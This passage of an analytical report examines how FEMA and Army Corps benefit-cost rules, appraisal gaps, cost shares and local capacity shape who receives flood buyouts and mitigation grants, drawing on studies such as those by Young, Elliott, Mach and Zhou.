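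Liscow and Sunstein's main example compares two levee projects. One would save 50 homes worth $210,000 each in a community with household incomes of $150,000. The other would save 100 homes worth $90,000 each where incomes are $50,000. Under the standard method, the richer community's project ranks first, by $10.5 million to $9 million. Using logarithms and spreading the losses over ten years, they calculate a welfare gain of 33 units for the richer community and 86 for the poorer one. Most of that lead comes from protecting twice as many families, and counting homes would also have reversed the ranking. The gain per family is only about 30 percent larger in the poorer community.

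The evidence for diminishing marginal utility comes largely from how much people pay to avoid risk, for example by buying insurance, and from surveys of their happiness. Liscow and Sunstein report that most of the estimates behind the 2023 default appear in a meta-analysis of 1,636 studies.

Some economists object that nobody can compare one person's happiness with another's. According to *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, this is why many of them prefer the Kaldor-Hicks test, which only requires each person to say which of two situations she prefers. But an agency that adds up damage across households has to decide how much a dollar counts for each one. The Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental campaign group, criticizes the Army Corps in *5 ways federal policymakers can bring equity into flood risk reduction* for assuming that a dollar is worth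 the same to every household. Liscow and Sunstein accept that some poor people may care little about money and some rich people a great deal. They claim that a dollar matters more to poor people on average, and the direction of that effect is much more certain than its size.

### Hard cases

Property value is least useful for measuring the losses of people who don't own property. About a third of American households rent, and the share is higher among poorer families. If a levee makes their street safer, the landlord may raise the rent and capture much of the benefit. Liscow and Sunstein expect renters to keep more of it where builders can easily add housing. Giving more weight to benefits in poor areas wouldn't solve this problem if the money went to landlords who live elsewhere. In a buyout, the purchase price also goes to the landlord. According to Headwaters Economics, a Charlotte-Mecklenburg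 official complained that people who didn't own property got nothing out of the federal program. That is probably too sweeping, since federal law provides relocation help for some tenants displaced by buyouts.

People can lose a lot when a mobile home is destroyed, even though its replacement value is low. If a mobile home costs $60,000 to replace and faces the same flood risk as House A, the formula credits about $37,000 for protecting its structure, compared with $248,000 for House A. Yet a family that loses the mobile home is just as homeless as one that loses House A. Many mobile home owners also rent the land underneath, so they may lose their place in the community if the park doesn't reopen.

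Some houses pass through a family for generations without a will or a formal transfer of title. The replacement value of such a house doesn't depend on the paperwork, so the formula counts the damage in full. The family has difficulty later, when it must prove ownership to sell the house to the government or qualify for repairs. Unclear title also makes it hard to sell the house or borrow against it, so the family has a harder time recovering from the same damage than a family with clear title.

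Some owners have valuable homes but little cash. A retired widow might live on $20,000 a year in a house with a building value of $400,000. At House A's flood risk, her expected annual damage equals her entire income, and the standard formula gives that loss a great deal of weight. The 2023 circular let agencies assign every home an average value, which would have reduced the calculated benefit of protecting hers. Liscow and Sunstein acknowledge this weakness of averaging. The widow may be able to sell or borrow against the house, so income alone would exaggerate her poverty. But if elevating the house costs $90,000, she could still struggle to pay the $22,500 needed for a 25 percent cost share.

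Other losses don't belong to any single building. Richwood, West Virginia, is a town of 2,100 people where more than 30 percent of residents live below the poverty line. Headwaters Economics reports that a 2016 flood destroyed 100 homes there, damaged another 80, and led to the closure of a nursing home and the local grocery store. Residents whose houses stayed dry lost those services too, and many must have lost neighbors. People could dispute any dollar figure for these losses, but leaving them out counts them as zero.

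The government departs most clearly from willingness to pay when lives are at stake. Poorer people can afford to spend less on reducing their risk of death, so applying willingness to pay strictly would place a lower value on their lives. Federal agencies instead use a single figure for every life, which Liscow and Sunstein put at about $12 million. That figure can change the result even for a cheap house. If four people live in House B, cutting each person's yearly chance of drowning by about 1 in 21,000 would add enough benefit for elevating the house to pass the cost-benefit test at a 7 percent discount rate. Few analyses of flood projects include such benefits, but the single figure shows that benefit-cost analysis can work without valuing people's losses according to their wealth.

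### Lower prices in Black neighborhoods

Houses in Black neighborhoods tend to be appraised and sold for less than similar houses elsewhere. *Appraised* (Howell and Korver-Glenn, 2022) used a large national database to compare similar homes in metropolitan areas with at least 500,000 people. It found that, among neighborhoods with the same socioeconomic status and comparable amenities, appraisals were $371,000 higher in White neighborhoods than in communities of color.

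The National Association of Real Estate Brokers found a smaller gap after controlling for housing quality, location, amenities and socioeconomic characteristics. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Report Finds a 30 Percent Racial Gap in Median Appraised Home Values* (2024) gives the adjusted medians for 2023 as $299,572 in Black neighborhoods and $430,915 in White ones. Howell and Korver-Glenn found that inequality had grown by 75 percent in a decade, while the brokers found that the gap narrowed between 2013 and 2022 and then widened. The two studies compared different groups of neighborhoods, which may explain part of why their results differ. The Abell Foundation's *Evidence of Racial Bias in Home Appraisals in the Baltimore Metropolitan Area* (2025) also found lower valuations in predominantly Black communities.

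Researchers dispute how much of this gap is due to discrimination. Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* defends the view that these homes are undervalued. Pinto and Peter of the American Enterprise Institute attribute the gap to socioeconomic status and borrower characteristics such as creditworthiness. Statistical controls can't fully settle the dispute, because two houses that look the same in a database may differ in ways that buyers notice.

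In *Mind the Appraisal Gap*, Jackson (2024) avoids part of the problem by comparing each appraisal with the price the buyer had agreed to pay. Jackson, an economist at a federal bank regulator, used data on millions of home purchases from mid-2018 to the end of 2020. About 9 percent of appraisals were below the agreed price. The rate was more than five percentage points higher in neighborhoods where most residents were minorities. Controlling for the property, the local market and the residents reduced the difference to 1.7 points. These controls included the share of buyers using federally insured loans, which Pinto and Peter had argued was a key factor, so their explanation seems to account for some of the gap but not all.

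Other results in the study are hard to explain by appraiser prejudice alone. Black and Hispanic buyers got low appraisals more often than White buyers in majority-minority neighborhoods, by about one percentage point, but less often in other neighborhoods. Minority appraisers were also more likely than White appraisers to value a house below its price. Jackson warns against reading the disparities as evidence of discrimination, since appraisers may know some neighborhoods less well.

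This method can't detect a gap in the prices themselves, because it treats the agreed price as the true value. If buyers pay less for the same house in a Black neighborhood, an appraisal that matches that lower price will look accurate. The small difference Jackson found is therefore compatible with the much larger ones in the other studies.

Appraisers' methods could preserve such a gap without anyone intending it. They value a house by looking at recent sales of comparable homes. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Howell accompanied appraisers on the job and found that they always took these sales from racially similar neighborhoods, even when incomes differed greatly. The practice has explicitly racist precedents. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition's *Faulty Foundations* cites an influential 1932 appraisal textbook that treated racial integration as a negative influence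 on home values. The coalition also sent testers to appraisers. According to American Banker's *Property comparisons are at heart of appraisal bias, advocacy groups claim*, the differences in value were smaller than the national ones, and the more striking result was the worse service that some Black participants received.

The evidence that apparently similar houses are valued differently is much stronger than the evidence that appraisers' prejudice is the cause. For disaster aid, the cause matters less than whether the houses really are alike. If they are, aid based on market value gives one family less for the same building, whether the difference comes from the appraiser, past buyers or segregation.

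### Which formulas use market value

These findings don't apply to FEMA's standard calculation for elevating a house or to the Army Corps's method, because both use replacement value, which leaves out location. Identical buildings therefore count equally in Black and White neighborhoods. Racial differences in wealth can still affect both methods, because richer families tend to own larger and better-built houses.

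Market value matters more for buyouts and for some recovery aid, such as Louisiana's Road Home grants after Hurricane Katrina, which depended partly on homes' value before the storm. If two comparable houses were priced at the brokers' adjusted medians, the owner in the Black neighborhood would get $131,343 less for a buyout. The government could also justify that buyout more easily because it costs less. A flooded house can qualify for FEMA's substantial-damage shortcut once repairs would cost half its market value, or about $150,000 in the Black neighborhood and $215,000 in the White one. A lower market value can make a family more likely to qualify for a buyout while leaving it less money to buy a home somewhere safer.

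## Who has been offered buyouts

FEMA has paid for more than 53,000 buyouts since 1989. Its records list the purchases it approved but leave out owners who refused an offer or never received one. The national studies therefore show who took buyouts more clearly than who was offered them.

### What happens to people who take a buyout

Young (2026), in *Does government-assisted relocation help households*, used a commercial database of address histories to follow 14,999 people whose homes entered the program between 2000 and 2017. Young compared them with 47,973 nonparticipants who also lived in mapped high-risk flood zones in the same ZIP codes, measuring how each group's moves and finances changed after the buyouts were approved so that lasting differences between the groups would not distort the result.

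Within five years, participants were 20 percentage points more likely than their neighbors to have moved. They were also about 13 points more likely to live outside the high-risk zone, though that difference shrank to about 5 points after 15 years as neighbors left too. The difference in moving isn't larger, even though the program demolishes homes, because some owners withdraw after approval, projects take more than six years on average from disaster to completion, and many neighbors would have moved anyway. Young's method also can't rule out that participants suffered worse flood damage than their neighbors, which could have driven them out even without a buyout.

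The program raised the chance of moving least for people from mostly Black neighborhoods, by about 6 percentage points, compared with 18 in neighborhoods that were less than 20 percent Black. For the first three years, people from mostly Black neighborhoods moved no more often than their neighbors. Those who did move were just as likely to reach safer ground. The evidence for an income gap is weaker than the evidence for a racial gap. The effect was 13 points in lower-income neighborhoods and 21 in higher-income ones, but Young reports that this difference is not statistically significant.

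Root (2026) reported in *FEMA's disaster buyout program is working* that the program has mostly paid for itself. Young's preferred estimate is a benefit-cost ratio of 0.84, which is short of breaking even. The ratio rises to 1.28 assuming the program caused every participant's move and everyone ended up somewhere safe. Both figures assume that a damaging flood would hit each home one year in five, and they leave out benefits such as better health.

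The 0.84 is probably too low, because it counts no benefit from buying out a household that would have left the flood zone anyway. A household that leaves without a buyout usually passes the house on to someone else, who then lives with the risk. Naked Capitalism's *FEMA Buyouts vs. Risky Real Estate* (2025) mapped moves out of buyout areas and found that most people who left had sold to a new owner or given up a rental. A buyout removes the building, so it also prevents the next resident's losses.

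Elliott and Wang's *Managed Retreat* traced 9,551 homeowners who sold through FEMA's main program between 1990 and 2017. Half moved no more than 7.4 miles by road. The sellers' average score on a ten-point scale of future flood risk fell from 5.6 at the old address to 2.1 at the new one, and only 8 percent moved somewhere riskier. These results have no comparison group, so they don't show how much of the improvement the buyouts caused. The sample also underrepresents the cheapest homes, because their sellers were harder to trace.

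Four in five of the owner-occupants who sold had lived in majority-White neighborhoods. They had stayed until they faced a higher flood risk than sellers in majority-Black neighborhoods did. Of the sellers from majority-White neighborhoods who moved within 20 miles, 96 percent went to another majority-White neighborhood. In metropolitan areas, 95 percent did, compared with the 77 percent Elliott and Wang would expect if people had chosen at random among the neighborhoods within reach.

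### Richer counties, poorer neighborhoods

*Managed retreat through voluntary buyouts of flood-prone properties* (Mach, Kraan et al., 2019) analyzed 43,633 FEMA-funded buyouts in 1,148 counties. Counties whose local governments had run buyouts had higher incomes, more education and denser populations than counties without any. But within the counties that had run buyouts, the ZIP code areas with buyouts had lower incomes, less education and more racial diversity than those without.

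These are differences between averages, and the groups overlap a good deal. The income figures also date from 2012 to 2016, while the buyouts go back to 1989. Some neighborhoods may have become poorer after the floods, in which case the figures would overstate how poor they were when the government started buying.

Both findings can be true because a neighborhood that is poorer than the rest of its county isn't necessarily poor. Suppose one county has a median income of $90,000 and buys homes in a neighborhood where the median is $60,000, while a second county has a median income of $45,000 and buys none. The buyouts are in the richer county and in its poorer neighborhood, but that neighborhood's median income is still $15,000 higher than the second county's.

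Rice University's *Flood buyouts benefit cities and their whitest at-risk neighborhoods* summarizes the first nationwide study of race in the program, which sociologists led by Jim Elliott published in 2020. They examined about 40,600 buyouts in stages. Among counties with similar flood damage, population and income, whiter ones were more likely to take part. Within counties, whiter neighborhoods were more likely to get at least one buyout, after the researchers controlled for the number and value of the homes. But once the program had reached an urban neighborhood, more owners sold in neighborhoods of color, except in New York and New Jersey after Hurricane Sandy.

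This result can be consistent with the finding that buyouts happen in more diverse areas, because the two studies made different comparisons. Mach and colleagues compared areas without adjusting for house prices, while Elliott's team tested whether race still made a difference between neighborhoods with similar prices. Buyouts could be concentrated in cheap areas, which tend to be more diverse, while the whiter of two equally cheap areas is still more likely to get one.

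The pattern reverses again at a smaller scale. In Young's data, participants tended to live in richer and whiter neighborhoods than nonparticipants in the same ZIP code.

| Comparison | Places with more access to buyouts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Between counties | Richer, denser | Mach and colleagues |
| Between ZIP code areas in a county | Poorer, more diverse | Mach and colleagues |
| Between neighborhoods with similar home values | Whiter | Rice University |
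| Within a ZIP code | Richer, whiter | Young |

A critic and a defender of the program can both cite national data correctly if they choose different rows.

### What could explain the pattern

The benefit-cost formula doesn't easily explain why poorer counties go without buyouts. The home's value nearly cancels out of the calculation, and the shortcuts that replace a full analysis favor cheaper houses. In 2019, FEMA accepted buyouts of up to $276,000 without a full analysis, while the median purchase price in Young's data was $87,160. Jowers, Ma and Timmins (2022), in *Racial Dynamics of Federal Property Buyouts in Flood-Prone Areas*, argue that the cost test makes low-value homes a target for buyouts. The formula may therefore help explain why buyouts within richer counties cluster in the poorer areas.

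Local staffing is a better explanation for the difference between counties. Mach and colleagues used a statistical model to find which characteristics best separated counties with buyouts from those without. The top three were total flood damage, population and population density. Income was not among them, so a county's size seems to matter more than its wealth. A populous county is more likely to have someone whose job is to write grant applications, and the typical project buys only three homes, so the paperwork for each home is considerable. But the researchers didn't count staff, and their model misclassified 40 percent of the counties that had buyouts. Other factors also matter, since Florida, Louisiana and Mississippi had the most flood damage of any states but ranked only 23rd, 18th and 21st in buyouts.

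North Carolina is a partial test of the cost share, because the state pays the 25 percent that FEMA doesn't cover. In *Identifying Obstacles to Equitable Flood Mitigation Funding*, Plough, Hino and colleagues (2026) tracked about 203,000 homes in the east of the state that their models estimated had flooded between 1996 and 2020. About 70 percent qualified for help, and nearly all of those were in communities that had applied for at least one project. But only about 4 percent of the qualifying homes in those communities were listed on an application. Of the homes listed, about 60 percent received funding.

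Most homes therefore drop out before FEMA can reject them, even where neither the town nor the owner has to provide the matching money. The study covers only North Carolina, so the cost share may still keep towns in other states from taking part. The formula could also exclude homes before FEMA reviews them, if officials leave out houses they expect to fail. But the homes that got through were in neighborhoods that were cheaper and had more Black residents than those of flooded homes in general. The opposite would be more likely if the formula were screening out cheap homes. The study combines buyouts with elevations, so its results may not hold for each separately.

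A town's tax base gives officials a reason to avoid buyouts or to buy only cheap houses. At a property tax rate of 1 percent, the town loses $4,000 a year by demolishing a $400,000 house and $1,000 a year by demolishing a $100,000 house. The Environmental Defense Fund notes that local governments benefit from keeping taxable homes in risky areas. The loss may be smaller than officials fear, because *Managed Retreat and Flood Recovery*, a working paper on New York's buyouts after Hurricane Sandy, reports that the buyouts raised nearby property values and attracted buyers with higher incomes. The tax motive would fit the pattern within counties, but none of these studies shows that officials chose houses for that reason.

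Buyout participation also depends on owners' choices. A family with savings and a house that still attracts buyers can sell privately within months, while others may wait years for the government or drop out and stay. This could explain why more owners sold in urban neighborhoods of color once the program arrived. In Houston, however, Grist reports that Elliott found White families in racially diverse areas were far more likely to accept buyouts than their Hispanic neighbors.

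### When the offer doesn't buy a safe home

A home's value hardly affects whether a buyout passes FEMA's test, but it largely determines what the owner is paid. Young reports average payments of $40,583 in heavily Black neighborhoods and $93,977 in heavily White ones. Young suggests that lower payments may be one reason people from mostly Black neighborhoods move less often and more slowly, because the money may not buy a comparable home outside the flood zone.

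Owners of color may also get less than their homes are worth on the market. Jowers and colleagues matched buyouts to property sales and predicted each home's market value from other sales in the same small area. They found that, relative to that value, families of color received 8 to 10 percent less than White families. They inferred each owner's race from surname and location, and they described the results as preliminary. They issued a new version of the paper in September 2026, so the estimate may have changed.

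This shortfall explains only a small part of the gap in average payments. If owners in heavily Black neighborhoods received 10 percent less than market value, paying them in full would raise their average payment by about $4,500, while the gap is more than $53,000. Most of the gap probably reflects lower home values, so even fair appraisals would leave many sellers with too little to buy a home somewhere safer.

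FEMA partly addresses the problem with a supplement of up to $31,000, which an owner may receive if they can show that the offer won't buy a comparable home on safe ground in the same community. But if an owner is offered $40,583 and the cheapest suitable home costs $100,000, the full supplement still leaves them more than $28,000 short, even before they pay off any mortgage.

Deductions from the purchase price can widen the gap. If an owner has already received insurance money or federal aid for repairs, the government subtracts it unless the owner can prove it was spent on them. Jowers and colleagues note that some towns ban rebuilding after a flood, so owners there cannot make repairs or get receipts for them. People who know the rules, or can pay someone who does, are more likely to keep the full price.

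Giving more weight to benefits for poor households in the benefit-cost formula could get more of their homes approved for buyouts, but each owner would still receive an offer based on the home's market value.

### A model of the cost share

In *Equity Implications of Federal-Local Cost-Sharing in Flood Buyouts*, Zhou (2026) uses game theory to ask how much the federal government would have to pay before poorer households would relocate nearly as often as richer ones. In the model, the federal government first sets its share of the cost. Local governments then decide whether to take part and how much to offer. Finally, each household chooses which year to leave, if it leaves at all.

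The model has three channels through which poorer households lose out:

- Poorer households are assumed to give less weight to future losses, because they have less access to credit, so they need a larger payment to leave at the same time as a richer household.
- Local governments want to protect their tax revenue, which reduces what they offer and affects which homes they prefer to buy.
- Communities with little money can't afford their share, so their residents get no offers.

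The first channel follows from the household's choice about timing. Let *M* be the cost of relocating, *S* the buyout payment, *D* the expected flood damage each year and *r* the household's discount rate. Waiting a year postpones the net cost of moving, *M* − *S*, but exposes the household to another year of flood damage. If *D* stays constant, leaving now is better when

*M* − *S* ≤ *D* × (1 + *r*) / *r*

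Zhou sets *r* at 12 percent for high-income households and 18 percent for low-income ones. With expected flood damage of $5,000 a year, a high-income household will leave now if moving costs it no more than about $46,700 after the government's payment, while a low-income household will leave only if moving costs it no more than about $32,800. The low-income household therefore needs almost $14,000 more from the government to leave at the same flood risk.

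Zhou ran the model on 34,493 simulated households in nine areas, including Houston, New Orleans and parts of New York City. With the federal government paying 75 percent, 1.1 percent of low-income households and 4.0 percent of high-income households relocated. Zhou reports the ratio of these rates as 0.26, although the household counts give 0.28. Raising the ratio to 0.70, which Zhou treats as nearly equitable, required a federal share of at least 85 percent and increased federal spending from $82 million to $375 million.

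The simulated house prices, incomes and flood zones draw on real data, and the flood damage estimates follow the Army Corps's method. The discount rates are assumptions based on earlier research, and the result depends heavily on them. If low-income households discount the future at 14 percent instead of 18, a federal share of 78 percent is enough. With a wider gap, 25 percent against 8 percent, the share must rise to 92 percent. The model also assumes that households know their flood risk and respond rationally to it.

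Zhou checked the model against four real buyout programs, and its predicted relocation rates were within about 16 percent of the actual rates. This supports the overall totals but doesn't test the main finding, the gap between rich and poor. None of the national studies shows a four-to-one gap in participation. In North Carolina, local governments pay no share, yet few homes reach the application stage, so a higher federal share might achieve less than the model predicts.

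Targeting the extra money may be cheaper than raising the federal share everywhere. Zhou finds that giving poorer communities a higher share would bring the ratio to 0.78 for $420 million, and compares this with $648 million for a uniform 90 percent share. But the uniform share would bring the ratio to 0.87, so the comparison overstates the saving from targeting. Judging by the model's results for 85 and 90 percent, a uniform share that reached 0.78 would cost roughly $500 million, which suggests a saving of about a sixth. Paying low-income households an extra $75,000 each would bring the ratio to 0.82 and help them pay for a safer home. A higher federal share would help with that only if the town raised its offer.

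### Renters and mobile-home owners

FEMA describes its buyouts as voluntary, but only the property owner can decide whether to sell. If a landlord sells, the tenants have to leave, including people who own a mobile home but rent the land beneath it. Some tenants can get federal relocation help, which covers moving costs and higher rent.

Renters and mobile-home owners appear fairly rarely in the buyout records. In Mach and colleagues' data, about 11 percent of buyouts with a recorded residence type were rentals, and about 8 percent of buyouts with a recorded building type were manufactured homes, which include mobile homes. FEMA left each field blank for roughly half of all buyouts, so the true shares could be quite different.

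Researchers also know much less about where tenants go than where homeowners go. One of the few studies of tenants tracked 245 households displaced by FEMA buyouts between 2006 and 2017, while Elliott and Wang's study included 9,551 homeowners. Evidence that buyouts move people to safer places comes mostly from owners, who are paid for their homes.

According to research described by Insurance Journal (2022), the procedures of FEMA's main buyout program favor single-family homeowners who are U.S. citizens, have a clear mortgage and can endure a burdensome process. Other federal programs can have similar effects. In Ruidoso, New Mexico, wildfires burned the surrounding forest in 2024, and a flood from the bare slopes killed three people in 2025. Lincoln County launched a buyout program in spring 2026 with the U.S. Department of Agriculture, which pays 75 percent of the cost. Rosenthal (2026),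 in *Who gets a buyout after rural New Mexico's flooding?*, reports that the county has approval for up to $220 million. If that is the total cost, $55 million must come from other sources.

The program offers homeowners what their property was worth before the fires. One of the first to benefit was a retired teacher with a cabin on the river who had been staying up at night to watch the water. The floods also wrecked homes in a local mobile home park. Rosenthal reports that many federal buyout programs exclude mobile-home owners, renters and immigrants, which can displace them or leave them feeling trapped in homes that may flood again.

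### Passed over or moved out

Critics of buyouts make two complaints that are easy to confuse. One treats a buyout as a benefit that poorer people aren't offered even when they want to leave. The other treats it as a burden on poorer people, who have to leave while the government protects richer areas so that residents there can stay.

The shortage of buyouts in poorer counties and the tiny share of flooded homes on North Carolina's applications support the first complaint, but they don't show how many of the missing households wanted to leave. Plough and colleagues could see whether a home appeared on an application, but not whether anyone had told the owner about the program.

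The concentration of buyouts in poorer neighborhoods fits the second complaint, but it would also fit a program meant to help the people most in need. Mach and colleagues could not tell which was happening. They note that economic studies of sea-level rise predict that rich, dense coastal areas will build defenses and poor, rural ones will retreat, because that minimizes total costs. So far, the prediction has not held between counties, since richer counties have used buyouts more. It could still hold within counties, but testing that would require comparing the households that were bought out with those that got a levee or an elevated house instead.

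Jowers and colleagues cite a survey of four cities in which about a third of buyout participants felt forced to take part. People under pressure to leave need a higher payment, or help to stay safely where they are. More outreach and a higher federal share would help people who have been passed over. Buying cheap homes faster could also help them, but it could put more pressure on people who already feel forced to sell.

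The substantial-damage rule, which cheap houses meet at a lower repair cost, can help owners who want to leave pass the cost test quickly. But owners whose houses are found to be substantially damaged also can't legally rebuild without making them flood-resistant. Those who can't afford that may have to sell, and FEMA still counts the sale as voluntary.

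## Who has won mitigation grants

Mitigation grants can also protect people where they live, by raising a house, building a levee or improving the drains. The benefit-cost formula is likely to favor expensive property most in these projects, because the cost of the work doesn't rise with the value of the buildings it protects. FEMA's elevation grants have gone heavily to rich or overwhelmingly White communities. The formula probably explains only part of this, because rules on ownership, insurance and cost shares also favor richer households, and many communities never apply.

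### Elevation grants

Between the early 1990s and 2022, FEMA spent $2 billion elevating 14,400 homes. E&E News spent a year investigating where the money went (Frank 2022, *FEMA home elevation funds could violate civil rights law*). It found that in 12 of the 18 states that had received almost all of the money, more than half went to communities where the median household income was above $100,000 or more than 90 percent of residents were White. Nationally in 2019, the median income was $65,700 and 60 percent of residents were White.

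Because that definition uses "or," a poor rural town that is 95 percent White counts the same as a rich suburb. The investigation also compares these communities with the whole country instead of with places that flood. If richer people own most of the houses near the water, even a fair program would give them a disproportionate share of the grants. The figures describe communities because FEMA doesn't record the race or income of the people it helps. The pattern is striking, but these figures don't measure how far the grants departed from need.

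### How much the formula could explain

The average grant was about $139,000. If FEMA paid its usual 75 percent, the average elevation cost about $185,000. At the flood risk of Houses A and B and a discount rate of 7 percent, avoided building damage alone would justify that cost only if the building were worth at least about $300,000. The largest grants reached $550,000 per home. On the same assumptions, justifying an elevation with a grant that large would require a building worth at least about $1.2 million. The full formula therefore strongly favors expensive houses where elevations are expensive.

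However, many elevations can use FEMA's standard benefit, which was $175,000 in 2019, instead of the full formula. That amount is close to the average cost, but the comparison is rough because the average covers three decades of prices.

Other rules exclude poorer households more directly. Frank notes that recipients must own their homes, hold federal flood insurance and, in many cases, contribute tens of thousands of dollars. A quarter of $185,000 is about $46,000, more than House B's family earns in a year. Resources for the Future's *POLITICO* (2022), an excerpt from the investigation, cites FEMA's finding that people with federal flood insurance have nearly twice the income of people without it. A new formula could help House B pass the cost test, but the family would still need flood insurance and the money to pay its share.

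Congress sometimes chooses mitigation projects itself. In March 2022, it passed a spending law with 68 earmarks worth $154 million for FEMA's mitigation program. Frank (2022), in *Congress earmarks climate grants for rich, white areas*, found that members of Congress had used them to send millions of dollars to affluent, largely White communities. Because Congress chose these projects directly, a ranking formula can't explain why those communities got priority.

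The Stafford Act bans discrimination in disaster aid, including on the basis of economic status. Lawyers who spoke to E&E News argued that the ban also covers rules that look neutral but exclude some groups more than others. David Maurstad, a senior FEMA official, defended the agency by citing its lack of data on race: "Because we don't collect it, we don't discriminate against individuals." This defense is weak because a rule that requires home ownership can exclude more Black families even if no one knows an applicant's race. But the missing data make discrimination harder to prove, and courts give FEMA wide discretion. Maurstad later told a congressional committee that FEMA was studying how to make its programs more equitable, according to E&E News.

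### Where poorer places drop out

The benefit-cost test could hurt poorer communities in two ways. Their projects may be less likely to reach a benefit-cost ratio of 1.0, or the work of calculating the ratio may discourage them from applying. In their 2023 RAND study, Miller and colleagues reported knowing of no clear, systematic evidence for or against either possibility.

In fiscal year 2020, FEMA considered 563 projects in the first national competition for BRIC, a mitigation grant program. It rejected 118 as ineligible, counting all reasons, and selected 22 of the remaining 445. The cost test could therefore have eliminated at most about a fifth of the projects, while more than 400 passed it but were not selected.

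| Outcome in the 2020 competition | Average benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|
| Selected | 3.5 |
| Reviewed but not selected | 6.3 |
| Eligible but not reviewed | 5.2 |
| Ineligible | 5.3 |

The winners had the lowest average ratio of these groups. A few very high ratios can distort an average, but the figures are consistent with FEMA's account that it uses the ratio to decide eligibility, not to rank projects.

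The ratios also don't reliably show who benefits. Independent studies estimate that federal mitigation saves $4 to $6 for every dollar spent, but many applicants stop counting benefits once their projects pass the benefit-cost test, so benefits to poorer residents may go unrecorded. Miller and colleagues suggest that FEMA could fix this by giving the ratio more influence over awards. For elevations, that could make the inequity worse. House A's ratio is four times House B's, so a rule that now only excludes some cheap houses would also rank the remaining ones lower. FEMA could offset this by weighting benefits by income.

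Among communities that applied, poorer ones did not generally do worse. *The Role of Local Capacity in Who Receives BRIC Funding*, by the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, compares successful and unsuccessful BRIC applications from fiscal years 2020 to 2022. It reports that applications from more socially vulnerable counties were more likely to advance in all three years. Applications from counties with less administrative capacity were more likely to advance in two of the three years, though this relationship was weak. Small, poor communities also had better chances in every version of the analysis.

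These results are based on the number of applications, not dollars, and a program can approve many small grants in poor counties while most of its money goes elsewhere. In 2020, 22 projects received 75 percent of BRIC's money. They tended to be expensive, with sponsors who could pay a larger share of the cost. Miller and colleagues note that seven coastal states and the District of Columbia were due to receive 90 percent of that year's funds.

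The analysis also leaves out communities that never applied. NRDC's *The BRIC Wall* argues that many of the places that most need the money lack the capacity to apply for it. An application can require engineering data, records of past floods and a lot of staff time. Suppose a village wants an $80,000 culvert that would bring $90,000 in benefits. If it has to pay a consultant $15,000 to prove this, the total cost rises to $95,000, which is more than the benefits. Most of the other federal agencies that Miller and colleagues examined required a formal analysis only for projects above a certain cost.

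A rule in force at the time made the benefit-cost test harder to pass for projects whose main benefits were to people. Applicants could count reductions in residents' stress and lost wages only if the project's ratio had already reached 0.75. A project at 0.70 could not use these benefits to pass, even if it would have helped more people than a project at 0.80.

North Carolina's records follow homes through the whole process. As the previous section described, only about 4 percent of eligible homes in communities that applied were listed on an application. But this step did not remove poorer neighborhoods in particular. Plough and colleagues report the typical White share of the population in the neighborhoods that remained at each stage:

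| Stage | Median White share of neighborhood |
|---|---|
| Home flooded | 69.3% |
| Community applied | 66.6% |
| Home listed on an application | 65.7% |
| Home received funding | 60.0% |

The largest change came between application and funding, and it favored neighborhoods with a smaller share of White residents. Funded homes were also in cheaper neighborhoods, though their prices were fairly typical there. Plough and colleagues describe the cost test as a structural cause of inequity in mitigation funding, but their results show the opposite pattern. The study combines buyouts with elevations, and cheap houses qualify more easily for buyouts, so the combined results may hide a bias in elevations.

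Owners of homes with greater flood exposure were hardly more likely to apply. This is a problem whichever measure of benefit FEMA uses, because FEMA can't prioritize a badly flooded house if its owner hasn't applied.

The evidence suggests that poorer communities are most likely to drop out before applying, perhaps because they lack staff, money or eligible owners, or expect to fail the cost test. Those that do apply have often done at least as well as richer communities.

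### Money from the 2021 infrastructure law

Many programs besides FEMA's fund levees, drainage and other large projects. In *Equity and Efficiency in the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law's Adaptation Investments*, Rudik, Lemoine and Marcheva (2025) traced $10.1 billion that the 2021 infrastructure law provided for adapting to climate hazards. The money paid for 2,100 projects between January 2022 and January 2024, including flood defenses, wildfire prevention and stronger roads.

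Researchers compared the spending in each census tract, a neighborhood-sized area, with two measures of damage. Funding rose with expected yearly losses based on past disasters. This measure multiplies the frequency and severity of hazards by the value of the buildings, farms and people exposed, so a tract with expensive buildings shows larger losses than one with cheap buildings and the same floods. The rise in funding may therefore partly reflect property values rather than good targeting.

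The other measure was projected damage from climate change for 2080 to 2099, including deaths, lost work and coastal damage. Funding was only weakly related to this measure, and the relationship came entirely from differences between states. Within a state, tracts facing greater projected damage did not generally get more funding. The projection assumes very high emissions and covers years far beyond the life of many projects, so the weak relationship doesn't necessarily mean officials chose badly.

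Funding also did not rise consistently with poverty. About 30 percent went to tracts that the government classed as disadvantaged, mostly for having many low-income residents. These tracts contain 32.7 percent of the population, so they got slightly less than their share, and the Biden administration's target was 40 percent. The distribution is fairly close to equitable if equity means giving everyone similar amounts, but not if it means favoring people who have less.

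The results differed a good deal by how the government distributed the money:

| Who chose the projects | Amount | Share reaching disadvantaged tracts |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies, through competitive grants | $1.32 billion | 52–53% |
| States, using federal formula grants | $1.92 billion | 36–42% |
| Federal agencies, at their own discretion | $6.81 billion | 23–25% |

The ranges depend on whether Rudik and colleagues divided each project's money by land area or by population. They often knew only roughly where a project was, so they spread its funding over the area within 10 kilometers. A levee that protects a rich waterfront could therefore count partly as spending on a poor neighborhood inland.

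The competitive group in the table includes 12 tribal programs, as well as grants for wildfire defense and watersheds. Tribal money probably reaches disadvantaged areas because that is its purpose. Rudik and colleagues put BRIC and Flood Mitigation Assistance in the state group, although FEMA awards much of BRIC's money through a national competition. The high figure for competitive grants therefore doesn't describe FEMA's main flood programs, and it is weak evidence that competitions are good for poor communities despite the burden of applying.

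The discretionary group includes the Army Corps's flood and coastal storm projects. The American Flood Coalition's *Turning the tide toward equity* argues that the Corps favors wealthy areas because it uses property values to approve and prioritize projects. The low share reaching disadvantaged tracts and the Corps's practice of seeking the largest net benefit are both consistent with this argument. But the group also includes forest clearing, tribal irrigation and other programs, so that share can't isolate the effect of the Corps's formula.

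States used their discretion differently. In many, formula money had no clear relationship with poverty. In some, it peaked in moderately poor tracts and fell in the poorest. States with environmental justice boards, which advise on fairness in environmental policy, sent a smaller share to disadvantaged tracts than other states did. States may have created the boards because they already had a problem, so the boards didn't necessarily cause the shortfall.

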